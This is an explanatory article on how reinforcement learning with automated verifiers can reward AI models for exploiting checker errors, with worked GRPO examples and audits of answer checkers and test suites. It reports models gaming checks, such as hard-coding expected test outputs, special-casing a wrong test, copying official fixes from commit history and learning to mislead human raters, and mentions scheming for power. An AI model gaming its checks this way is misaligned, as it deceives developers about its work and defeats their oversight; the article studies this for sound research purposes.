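# Exploitable errors in automated verifiers and test-based rewards

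## How reward errors favour some models, and why developers turned to automated verifiers

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a rating for the result, and is trained to make highly rated behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a large body of writing. For some years the ratings came mostly from people, or from a second neural network trained to imitate their ratings. From late 2024 developers increasingly took them from ordinary programs, such as scripts that compare a final answer with an answer key, tests that run submitted code, and proof checkers. A program that scores a model's output without a human is called an automated verifier, and training on its scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

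Human raters make mistakes, so a model can earn reward for work its developers did not want, and training then reinforces whatever produced that work. Some researchers hold that replacing raters with programs ends this problem wherever a program can do the scoring, while others think training will instead reinforce whatever benefits from the programs' mistakes.

### From scores to behaviour

A widely used algorithm for this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a typical run. At each step the procedure draws 32 questions, and the model writes 16 responses to each. The 16 differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A program scores every response. The procedure then gives each response an "advantage", which measures how well it did against the other responses to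 the same question:

$$A = \frac{r - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r$ is the response's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of its group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Finally, the procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It keeps the changes small by capping how far one update can usefully shift a response's probability and by penalizing drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version that learned its reasoning from such rewards alone, went through 10,400 of these steps.

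If only one of four responses to a programming task passes the tests, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The passing response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four pass or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. With pass-or-fail rewards, the advantage of an accepted response is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the share of the group that the verifier accepts. This is +1 when half the group passes and +3.87 when one response in sixteen does, so an accepted response is reinforced most strongly when nearly all the others fail.

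The formula does not measure whether the work is any good. If the one passing program does not solve the problem and only contains a table of the outputs that the tests expect, its advantage is still +1.73. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, makes the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. An idealised analysis shows that GRPO raises a model's probability of success above that of the reference copy, and this analysis holds for any pass-or-fail reward.

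It helps to keep two scores apart. The verifier reward is the score that training uses. The true reward is the score that a perfect check of the intended task would give. A false positive is wrong work that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is correct work that it rejects. Writing $\tilde{r}$ for the verifier reward and $r^*$ for the true reward, Gupta and Joshi define the two rates as

$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde{r} = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde{r} = 0 \mid r^* = 1).$$

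A string-matching checker that rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2" produces a false negative. A test suite produces a false positive when it passes a buggy program because no test triggers the bug.

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, but it is easy to misread as the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If a model solves 1% of a set of hard problems, and the verifier accepts every correct response and 2% of the wrong ones, about two thirds of the rewarded responses are wrong. What counts as a verifier error also depends on what the developers intend. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer that rests on flawed steps counts as a false positive.

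### Why a flawed reward disadvantages the intended goal

Two models of equal ability can approach a task differently. An intended-goal model tries to do the task as its developers meant it. An exploiting model does whatever the reward process scores highly, including wrong work that the process accepts. These labels describe patterns of behaviour, and the argument doesn't depend on models having desires in the human sense.

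Where the reward is accurate, the two behave alike and score alike. Where it is wrong they can come apart, and the difference runs in one direction. If a wrong response passes, the exploiting model can fall back on it whenever the correct one is too hard. If a correct response fails, the exploiting model can give something else that passes. And where the correct response scores best, it gives the correct response. Over a whole training run its reward is therefore at least as high as that of the intended-goal model, and strictly higher as soon as one usable error turns up. (This supposes that the exploiting model can tell, or can learn, what the process accepts.)

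*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training as a way of gaining power later, discusses the strength of this pressure in terms of "slack", the room that training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. Training with little slack is like a financial firm that fires anyone whose profits slip, while training with a lot of slack is like a firm whose staff can drink martinis at lunch as long as they bring in some money now and then. When slack is low, if a certain kind of model would earn less reward than its abilities allow, that is a strong reason not to expect training to produce it. The remaining candidates are models whose goals track reward very closely on the inputs used in training.

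An intended goal fails that test if the reward is faulty, and Carlsmith's examples of faults come from human feedback. One, which he takes from the journalist Kelsey Piper, imagines asking an AI system whether it wants to help humans. A rater would plausibly prefer a warm yes to a rambling, hedged reply, even if the hedged reply were truer, and so honesty would cost the model reward. (Carlsmith's own term "specified goal" means the thing that the process actually rewards. Under a faulty reward, a model that pursues the specified goal in his sense is not an intended-goal model.)

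Carlsmith is wary of relying on slack, which lets models survive training even if they earn slightly less reward than they could, to avoid this problem. Slack widens the range of models that training could produce, but that alone gives no reason to think the resulting model will have the goal its developers wanted. He allows that such a reason may exist, since a policy like "just be honest" may be simpler or more natural than honesty with exceptions, and training may favour simple policies for reasons apart from reward.

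*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) applies the argument to rewards that come partly from a program. Its example is a coding agent whose reward on each task is the number of test cases passed plus a score from a reward model, a neural network trained to rate responses. The agent contains what the paper calls cognitive patterns, computations that make some actions more likely in some contexts. Reinforcement learning gives more influence to the patterns whose actions brought reward. A pattern that aims to pass the correct tests gains influence, but less than it could, because the agent would earn more reward by also passing the erroneous tests and getting a higher score from the reward model.

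In the four-response group, a single bad test can give a wrong program a higher score than a correct one. In one example, the specification asks for halves to be rounded up, one test mistakenly expects a half to be rounded down, and the task rewards only programs that pass every test. One of the four programs follows the specification and fails the bad test. Another is identical except for a special case that returns the wrong value the test expects, so it passes. The other two are broken. The correct program is a false negative and gets −0.58, the same as the broken ones, while the program with the special case is a false positive and gets +1.73.

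Mallen and Shlegeris describe several kinds of motivation that would lead a model to exploit reward errors and earn the maximum reward. The model might seek reward for its own sake, or it might seek long-term power and perform well in training to get it. It might also be driven by a "kludge", a bundle of narrow habits, which could include a habit of satisfying erroneous tests that appears only when such tests are present. Models with these different motivations can behave the same way during training. They could behave very differently afterwards, but the shared behaviour is what matters for judging a verifier.

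Mallen and Shlegeris place substantial limits on their own argument. They think many current models probably finish training without ever trying some of the exploits that the reward would favour. Under GRPO, a response can get an advantage only if it appears in a sampled group. Training also stops well short of the optimum, so much of a model's behaviour still reflects its pre-training, and pre-training may already favour the intended goal if developers have described it clearly. They compare selection to Bayesian updating, where the final odds depend partly on the starting odds. The order in which a model tries exploits can also matter, because a model penalised early on for a crude exploit may never try the subtler version that would have been rewarded.

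The intended goal might also keep most of its influence, with a few exploiting habits taking over where it earns less reward. Training on a bad test might also change the model's beliefs but not its aims, so that it comes to think its developers want hard-coded answers. Such a model would behave like an exploiting model until someone convinced it that they don't.

Even with these qualifications, every usable reward error puts the intended-goal model at a disadvantage. Whether that disadvantage determines which model training produces depends on how much extra reward the error gives, how often the model encounters it and how long training continues. Carlsmith guesses that reinforcement learning had more slack than pre-training when he wrote, and that developers could reduce it by training longer and on more data. The limits on this effect may therefore weaken as training runs grow.

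### The case for scores from programs

Mallen and Shlegeris name two ways to make training favour the intended goal: bring the reward closer to what developers want, or change the training instructions to match what the reward favours. Automated verifiers attempt the first. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method before them, people compared pairs of responses, and developers trained a reward model to predict their preferences and then trained the language model against the reward model. Long enough training runs tended to produce responses that the reward model overrated. Earning reward by satisfying the check while failing the task is called reward hacking.

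The main kinds of verifier replace that learned judgement with a fixed procedure.

- An **answer checker** extracts the final answer from a response, puts it in a standard form and compares it with a reference answer, by matching strings, by allowing a numerical tolerance or by testing whether two formulas are algebraically equal. To make extraction reliable, developers often require the model to put its answer in a marked box.
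- **Unit tests** run a submitted program on chosen inputs and compare what comes out with what should.
- A **proof checker**, such as the one in the proof assistant Lean, takes a claim and a proof in a formal language and confirms that each step follows by the rules of logic.

Some developers also use a language model to judge responses against a reference answer, but this reintroduces a learned component and its weaknesses.

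*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an openly documented recipe for training language models, introduced the name RLVR. It kept the objective of training from human feedback but replaced the reward model with a verification function. A response received 10 points if it passed the function's check and zero otherwise. The roughly 30,000 prompts came from two collections of mathematics problems and a set of instructions with checkable constraints, each of which had its own small checking program. This stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K from 84.3% to 87.6%, with smaller gains on harder mathematics and on following instructions. Adding the reward model's score to the verifier's gave worse results on GSM8K than using the verifier alone, and seemed to add noise.

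The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends rule-based checks wherever they apply, such as for boxed answers in mathematics and test cases in programming, on the grounds that this approach is "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* reported that the company had not used neural reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had seen them succumb to reward hacking in large-scale training and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power.

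The schedule for the final R1 model fits that explanation. DeepSeek used reward models for general tasks, where no rule could judge the response, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that training on them for longer could lead to hacking. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had trained on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps, during which its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Answers in that competition are single numbers, so it is hard to see how a model could gain so much by fooling a checker. This is good evidence that a rule-based reward can track real ability through a very long run. However, DeepSeek observed hacking only with reward models, and *DeepSeek-R1* takes the reliability of its rules as a premise.

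Others made stronger claims for automated verifiers. Gupta and Joshi report that the paper on PRIME, a training method from Cui and colleagues, calls exact matching of answers unhackable. PRIME learns to score the individual steps of a solution. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it derives those scores from a rule-based verifier's final verdicts. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write that a model "cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker", and call such a program's verdict an indisputable signal.

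The claim is true of compilers but of limited use, because a compiler establishes only that a program obeys the rules of its language. Tests check whether the program does its job, but they cover only a few of very many possible inputs. The claim is better supported for proof checkers, though a proof checker verifies only the formal version of a statement, which may differ from what its author meant. More recent work tends to add a condition. *VeriGate* (2026), which combines rewards for final answers with rewards for single steps, calls answer-based rewards difficult to hack "when the verifier is trustworthy", and almost all of the dispute is about that condition.

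### Whether the advantage disappears or moves

The rival view is that the selection argument applies to automated verifiers as well as human raters. The argument needs only a reward that is wrong for some responses and a model that can produce them. Gupta and Joshi write that a verifier is a program with failure modes of its own, and that because training optimises for what the program rewards, its errors end up in the model's behaviour. On this view, replacing raters with programs changes which errors a model can exploit, but a model that exploits them still has an advantage.

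The advantage might even grow with an automated verifier, because a program makes the same mistake every time the same feature appears, so a model that has found a loophole can keep using it. A person who misjudges one response may judge a similar one correctly later. Defenders of verifiers can answer that developers can inspect and repair a program's rules in a way they can't with a rater's judgement, and that a narrow check on a numerical answer leaves few loopholes.

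Lambert and colleagues reported overoptimisation in the paper that named the method. As they loosened the penalty that holds the model near its starting point, average scores across their wider set of tests usually fell, and some runs that beat the released model on GSM8K and on following instructions did worse on other tests. This could happen without any exploitation, since a model that practises one skill hard may lose others. That explanation is less convincing for the prompts with constraints, where they also documented overoptimisation, because the program checks only whether a response meets the stated constraint, not whether the rest of it is worth reading.

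DeepSeek expects machines to master any task that a verifier can effectively evaluate. But *DeepSeek-R1* lists reward hacking among the approach's unsolved problems, because dependable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing.

A model that exploits verifier errors loses its advantage on a task only if a correct response scores at least as well as every wrong response the model could learn to give. A low error rate on a sample of ordinary responses does not establish this, because the exploiting model learns to produce more of the wrong responses that the verifier accepts. Even if the verifier wrongly accepts only one response in a thousand, the model can keep its whole advantage if it can learn to give that response every time.

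## What to compare: the errors of human raters and of programs

The concern that a model can exploit a program's errors more easily than a human rater's combines three claims. The first is that the program's errors are systematic, so the same wrong output passes every time. The second is that a model can find them by trial and error. The third is that they are reusable, so one trick earns reward on many tasks. Each claim needs its own test, because an error can have one of these properties without another.

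### Three claims and how to test them

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic verifier errors. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the response is correct. For example, a rater makes random errors if they give the wrong verdict one time in ten, whatever the work looks like. A systematic error also depends on another feature, such as a keyword or a number close to the right one, and recurs whenever that feature appears.

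When a program accepts a wrong response, a developer can test whether the error is systematic by submitting other wrong responses, some with the feature suspected of causing the error and some without, and comparing how often each group passes. If the rates differ, the error follows a pattern that a model could learn. Resubmitting the original response reveals little about a program, since most programs give the same verdict on the same input.

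An error can matter even if it isn't part of a wider pattern. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that a weak test suite passes the same wrong program at every attempt. Studies that found training robust to verifier errors had mostly assumed noise that changes between attempts and averages out. A persistent error doesn't average out, so the wrong program keeps earning reward for as long as the model trains on that task.

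How easily an error is discovered depends on the model as well as the verifier. A false positive's trigger is the feature that makes the verifier accept wrong work. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A developer can check this by sampling many responses and looking for wrong ones that pass, or by planting a loophole and counting the training steps before the model uses it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi survey, researchers planted eight biases in a judge, a language model that scores responses. The trained model learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

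*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) provides a measure of reusability called universality, the share of tasks on which the verifier accepts the same wrong response. A developer can estimate it by taking a wrong response that passed on one task and submitting it on all the others. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted exactly one wrong answer for each. They varied only how many problems shared that answer, so the false-positive rate stayed the same. On average, false positives ended up as 2.5% of rewarded responses when no two problems shared a wrong answer and 16% when all 64 did, though the 16% figure varied widely between runs.

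Counting identical responses can miss a reusable method. Programs that return the expected outputs without computing them look different for each task but use the same method. By contrast, the errors in the wrong programs that Zhang describes are persistent, but each is specific to one task, so a buggy solution to one exercise earns no reward on the next.

### Why the error rate is the wrong measure

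Suppose that an intended-goal model and an exploiting model can both solve the same 60% of tasks. On the other 40%, the intended-goal model submits an honest attempt that is wrong, and the exploiting model submits whichever wrong response is most likely to pass. Three scorers judge their work:

- A careless rater makes random errors, rejecting 10% of correct work and accepting 10% of wrong work.
- A verifier makes no errors except that 5% of tasks have a loophole, which the exploiting model knows and the intended-goal model never triggers.
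- An impressionable rater makes the same random errors as the careless one, but accepts 30% of wrong work when it sounds confident.

| Scorer | Error rate on the intended-goal model's work | Intended-goal model's average reward | Exploiting model's average reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless rater | 10% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Verifier with a loophole | 0% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Impressionable rater | 10% | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.08 |

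The careless rater is wrong far more often than the verifier, but gives the exploiting model no advantage. The other rater has the same error rate as the careless one on the intended-goal model's work, but rewards exploitation. In an audit that measured errors only on honest work, the verifier would rank first and the two raters would tie.

The gap between the two models is

$$\Delta = c\,(a_E - a_I) + (1-c)\,(b_E - b_I)$$

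where $c$ is the share of tasks that both models can solve. On those tasks, $a_I$ and $a_E$ are the chances that the scorer accepts what the intended-goal model and the exploiting model submit. On the remaining tasks, the corresponding chances are $b_I$ and $b_E$. In all three examples a correct response is the likeliest to pass, so both models submit one whenever they can and the first term is zero. The second term is $0.4 \times (0.1 - 0.1) = 0$ for the careless rater, $0.4 \times (0.05 - 0) = 0.02$ for the verifier and $0.4 \times (0.3 - 0.1) = 0.08$ for the impressionable rater. The verifier would need loopholes on 20% of tasks to favour exploitation as much as the impressionable rater does.

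Random errors produce no gap for a reason that Gupta and Joshi's model of verifier errors makes explicit. If errors depend only on the true reward $r^*$, which is 1 for correct work and 0 for wrong work, the expected verifier reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{r} \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r^*$$

A model can raise this only by raising $r^*$, which means doing the task. The factor in brackets is the Youden index, $J$, which measures how much of the correct signal remains after the errors. For the careless rater, it is $1 - 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Random errors may slow learning, but correct work is still the best policy as long as $J$ is above zero.

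The first term of the gap matters when a scorer rejects some correct work. If a verifier rejects correct answers in one format, the exploiting model can switch to another and gain on tasks that both models can solve. The effect is worse when a wrong response passes more reliably than a correct one. Suppose the careless rater also accepted one flattering reply every time. The exploiting model would then give that reply on every task, even those it could have done correctly, and score 1.00 against 0.58. A pass-or-fail verifier that never rejects correct work cannot create this incentive, because a correct response already gets the highest possible score.

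These figures assume that the models have equal ability and can solve the same tasks, that the intended-goal model's honest failures don't happen to contain the trigger, and that the exploiting model already knows what passes. They also assume that the loopholes are spread evenly over easy and hard tasks. If all the loopholes were in tasks that the models can solve, the verifier's gap would be zero, and if they were all in tasks that the models can't solve, it would be 0.05. A developer therefore needs to know which tasks have loopholes as well as how many loopholes there are.

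Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a similar condition for sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. When training optimizes only weakly for reward, sycophancy increases if responses that agree with the false belief score higher on average than responses that correct it. They average over the responses the starting model gives, whereas the gap above assumes that the exploiting model has already found the best wrong response. The gap therefore measures the possible gain in reward, which a model may never fully reach in training.

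### Slips and shared biases in human ratings

Human errors would differ sharply from those of programs if they were like the careless rater's. People are inconsistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like chatbots to use stored personal information. Ten participants compared the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it only slightly better.

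If each participant had a fixed preference and departed from it at random, 68% agreement would imply a departure in about one judgement in five, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. This estimate ignores ties, and a changed answer is not always an error because these were questions of taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) has a more extreme example, in which one annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model.

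Automated judges tend to be more consistent than human raters, but not always by much. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) reports that a language model scoring sections of research papers reproduced its own scores more closely than human annotators reproduced theirs, but that this consistency does not make the model's scores more accurate. In *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026), the error that remained after fitting a single set of preferences was 0.32 for GPT-4o, 1.14 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.25 for human evaluators. Part of the human error reflects differences between people, but Llama's error was nearly as large even though it is a single model.

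Some of the inconsistency in human ratings is probably random, and a model can't exploit that part. But people also make the same mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The researchers also checked a sample themselves as a stand-in for expert judgement. Crowdworkers marked errors in 2.2% of the authoritative answers and 7.1% of the cautious ones, while the researchers marked errors in 24.6% and 12.5% of those they checked. The crowdworkers therefore reported fewer errors in the authoritative answers, even though those answers contained more. This is the impressionable rater's bias, in a stronger form than the worked example assumed.

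Confidence is one of several features that can mislead human raters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that they also favour longer responses and responses that agree with them. A language model can easily produce all of these features in answer to almost any question, so these systematic biases can be exploited repeatedly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people accept wrong work under a time limit. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a two-choice question about a long passage. They accepted 41.0% of a model's wrong answers before it trained on a reward model built from human evaluations, and 65.1% afterwards, because such training can teach a model to persuade. Many automated verifiers would have to be very poor to accept wrong answers this often, though the evaluators would presumably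 have done better with more time.

The programming half of the study further weakens the contrast between human raters and programs. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues found that people judging a program wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for it. They then built an artificial rater that accepts any program that passes the two simplest tests in the official suite. Its verdicts correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person and another. Correctness on the full suite correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49. With ten minutes per program, people judged programs much like a small test suite does, and both could accept a program that fails only on unusual inputs.

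Developers can average several ratings of each response, but this reduces only some kinds of error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain that more labels reduce the effect of raters' lapses if those lapses are independent and centred on a stable preference. Averaging does not remove the error if the work itself shifts judgements in one direction, for instance because long exposure to distressing material changes what raters reward. The paper offers this shift as a hypothesis to test and does not measure it, but averaging would also fail to remove any other bias that raters share.

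In the worked example, averaging the scores of a hundred impressionable raters leaves the gap at 0.08. A majority vote would almost eliminate the gap if confident wording fooled different raters on different responses. But if the same 30% of confident wrong responses fooled every rater, the vote would widen the gap to 0.12, because it would remove the random errors that gave the intended-goal model some reward for its failures. Automated judges also share errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language models used as judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

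### Reward models as fixed scorers

In most training from human feedback, the scores come from a reward model, not directly from people. Until developers retrain it, a reward model gives a particular response the same score every time. A training run can also query it as often as it could query a program. The usual alternative to an automated verifier therefore also makes repeatable errors.

A reward model can also make errors that its raters don't. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness). The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences and at −0.12 with human preferences, so the model rewarded features that people slightly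 disliked.

Some of this may come from small imbalances in the training labels. When only one of two responses used jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, and a reward model can learn that slight preference as a general rule. The pattern does not hold for flattery, which the reward models favored about as strongly as people did. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds biases even in state-of-the-art reward models, including a preference for the writing style of particular model families, which can raise a response's score regardless of its quality.

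A model can learn about such errors by reading, without trial and error. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model on synthetic documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting only 47 of the biases, but it began to exploit the other five as well. The setup was artificial, but the result shows that a model can apply a general policy of satisfying the scorer to errors it has only read about. The mechanism is not specific to reward models, so published descriptions of a verifier's weaknesses could have the same effect.

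A pass-or-fail verifier cannot score any response higher than a pass, but a reward model has no such ceiling, so it can score a bad response above a good one. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong optimisation, rare bad responses with extremely high scores can make a behaviour more common even if it scores worse on average.

### What changes when a program gives the score

Programs can give far more verdicts than people can. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run, with 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, needed about 5.3 million verdicts. At three minutes per verdict, the limit in Wen and colleagues' reading task, people would need roughly 266,000 hours. *Research Update* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes algorithmic scoring as attractive because the tests are reusable, run quickly and need no manual review. The same properties let a model make millions of attempts,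 including rare ones that happen to hit a loophole. In this respect, programs differ from human raters in degree, and hardly at all from reward models.

Fatigue is also a difference of degree, since a program avoids the errors that people make when they tire. The ability to change standards during the work is a difference of kind. A person who sees the same odd trick for the fifth time can look into it and reject it from then on, even if no one foresaw the trick, while an ordinary test suite applies the same checks to every copy. The practical value of this ability depends on how developers organise the rating, because if the copies go to different raters, no one may notice the repetition. Wen and colleagues showed each question to an evaluator only once, because a second encounter might have improved that person's judgement, so their error rates leave out any protection such learning would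 give.

Human raters and programs also differ in kind because a person can ask what a task was for, while a program checks only the conditions that its developers wrote down. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) examined the verifiers for two collections of tasks in which an AI agent operates apps or workplace software. The verifiers rejected 252 of 261 runs in which work had been deliberately left out or done wrong. A person who had asked for one payment would object if the agent made two, but all six runs in which the agent carried out an action twice earned the full reward because they passed the same tests as the correct runs.

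Six runs are a small sample. Repeating an action also earns a model no more than doing it once, so it helps an exploiting model only if repeating the action is easier or safer than checking whether it worked the first time. Agents do sometimes repeat an action when they can't see its outcome, so a model pursuing the intended goal may trigger this error as well. More broadly, METR notes that many goals, such as good documentation, are hard to express as an algorithm at all. People can use their understanding of what was intended when something looks wrong, although the evaluators who relied on two or three simple tests show that they don't always do so.

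A program's errors are also much easier to reproduce. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of answer checkers for mathematics, transforms known answers in ways that determine in advance whether the result is correct. Nobody has to label the results, and the audit can run every combination of answer, transformation and checker on an ordinary processor. A developer can then replay any failure exactly. An equivalent audit of human raters would have to pay people to judge thousands of near-identical items, and their answers would change from one day to the next.

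Errors in the two kinds of scorer also point to different causes. Shapira and colleagues argue that if a verifier for objective correctness systematically favours bad behaviour, its developers have specified the check wrongly. A reward model that does so may be reproducing its raters' preferences, and correcting it means overruling them. Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained and well-motivated annotators could reduce human bias, so human errors can be partly corrected. But a correction to a program applies to every later submission, whereas new instructions to raters work only as far as each rater follows them.

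## Finding the errors in answer checkers and unit tests

An audit can trace a response through the verifier. Gupta and Joshi identify four places where errors enter: the reference that the developers supply, the step that extracts and tidies the answer, the check itself, and any access that lets the model alter the check. A verifier can have errors in all four places, and fixing those in one does not fix the others.

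### Four places to look

The reference answer may itself be wrong. EvalPlus, a 2023 project, found that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a collection of short Python exercises, were wrong. A later study found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of tasks that ask for a database query. Gupta and Joshi summarise both. When the reference is wrong, the verifier rejects the right answer (a false negative) and accepts the wrong one in the key (a false positive). A model that works out the right answer then gets no reward, while a model that memorised the key during pre-training still passes.

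Next, the verifier has to find the answer in the response and put it in a standard form. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can change a model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 percentage points. The September 2026 audit *Where the Verifier Fails* gave four widely used checkers correct answers in the marked box that many developers require. One checker accepted none of them, and the most lenient accepted 75.1%. Not every checker includes a step for extracting the answer from the box, so none of the four was malfunctioning. But a developer who asks for boxed answers and uses the wrong checker will reject correct work every time.

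The check itself may be too loose or too strict. One of the same four checkers treats two numbers as equal if they differ by at most one part in ten thousand. When the audit tested integers that were off by one, the checker rejected all of them when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 up, because 10,001 differs from 10,000 by exactly the permitted margin. At one million, the same rule accepts any answer within 100. A model still has to get close to use this loophole, so it mostly rewards estimates and careless arithmetic. Other checks can be passed without even a close answer. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that on τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer, the agent can pass by doing nothing or by listing every possible answer.

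Finally, a model that works in the same environment as the verifier may be able to change the tests, read the answers or alter the reported result. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes IQuest-Coder-V1, a model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fix from the project's commit history, the record of past changes. Because the copied fixes were correct, better tests would not have caught them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, from its rankings after it found some models doing the same.

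### Why answer checkers reject and unit tests accept

An answer checker compares a response with one known answer. It accepts few wrong answers, but it rejects some correct ones because they are written differently. A test suite rejects only programs that fail on the tested inputs, so it accepts a wrong program whose bugs affect only other inputs. It also accepts correct programs, provided that the tests demand nothing beyond the task. Whether a verifier tends to accept wrong work or reject correct work therefore depends on what it checks. Gupta and Joshi find this pattern across the studies they survey, along with exceptions that fit the same reasoning. For example, some checkers of logic puzzles accept wrong work because they test only a proxy for the goal.

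Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, measured both kinds of error in three common checkers for mathematics. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four datasets, collected responses from several models, and had GPT-4o judge whether each final answer matched the reference. Two people checked 200 of these judgements and agreed closely with them. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was about 99% or higher for every checker. Recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, was lower. For a strong reasoning model, a smaller model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, recall was as follows:

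| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% |

The rejected answers included 45° where the reference was π/4, and a product written out where the reference used the symbol for combinations. Recall was lower on answers from strong models than on those from weak ones, because strong models solve some of the harder problems whose answers the rules handle badly. It was also lower on the newer and more varied datasets. The compilers of most of these datasets chose short answers that are easy to check, so other subjects should be harder. Gupta and Joshi report recall of only 35% to 58% on general-science questions.

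High precision doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate. On Skywork-OR1, 98.8% of the answers that the Hugging Face checker accepted were correct. If the model had solved two thirds of the problems, the checker would have accepted about 2% of its wrong answers. That rate is still small, but it applies to honest attempts, and a model exploiting the checker would search for more wrong answers that the checker accepts.

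To locate the wrong rejections more exactly, *Where the Verifier Fails* applied 43 transformations to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts. The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent rewrites in the formats each is supposed to handle. For a popular library in its default settings, whitespace and punctuation, rather than difficult mathematics, accounted for 93.0% of the wrong rejections. Adding a full stop or a line break to an accepted answer could cause a rejection. Another configuration of the same library gave a different verdict on 49.9% of the rewrites, so knowing only which library a verifier uses gives a developer little information about its error rate.

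The audit also counts missing verdicts separately from rejections. The checker with the loose tolerance returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites, usually because it could not parse them, and accepted the rest. If the training code scores a missing verdict as zero, the model gets the same reward as it would for a rejection, but the developer has to fix the parser rather than the comparison.

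These figures describe a constructed list of rewrites. Real models don't produce all the variants equally often, so a checker that accepts 53.8% of the list may accept a much larger share of correct answers in training. These errors also give an exploiting model little lasting advantage, because an intended-goal model can learn to leave out a full stop just as easily, and the developer can specify the format in the prompt.

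### Wrong programs that pass

EvalPlus gave an early measure of how many wrong programs weak tests accept. When the project expanded HumanEval's test suites 80-fold in 2023, models' pass rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. But larger suites can also fail correct programs. Gupta and Joshi cite Zhang's comparison on MBPP, another set of short exercises, where the original tests accepted 15.3% of the samples that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these accepted samples were wrong.

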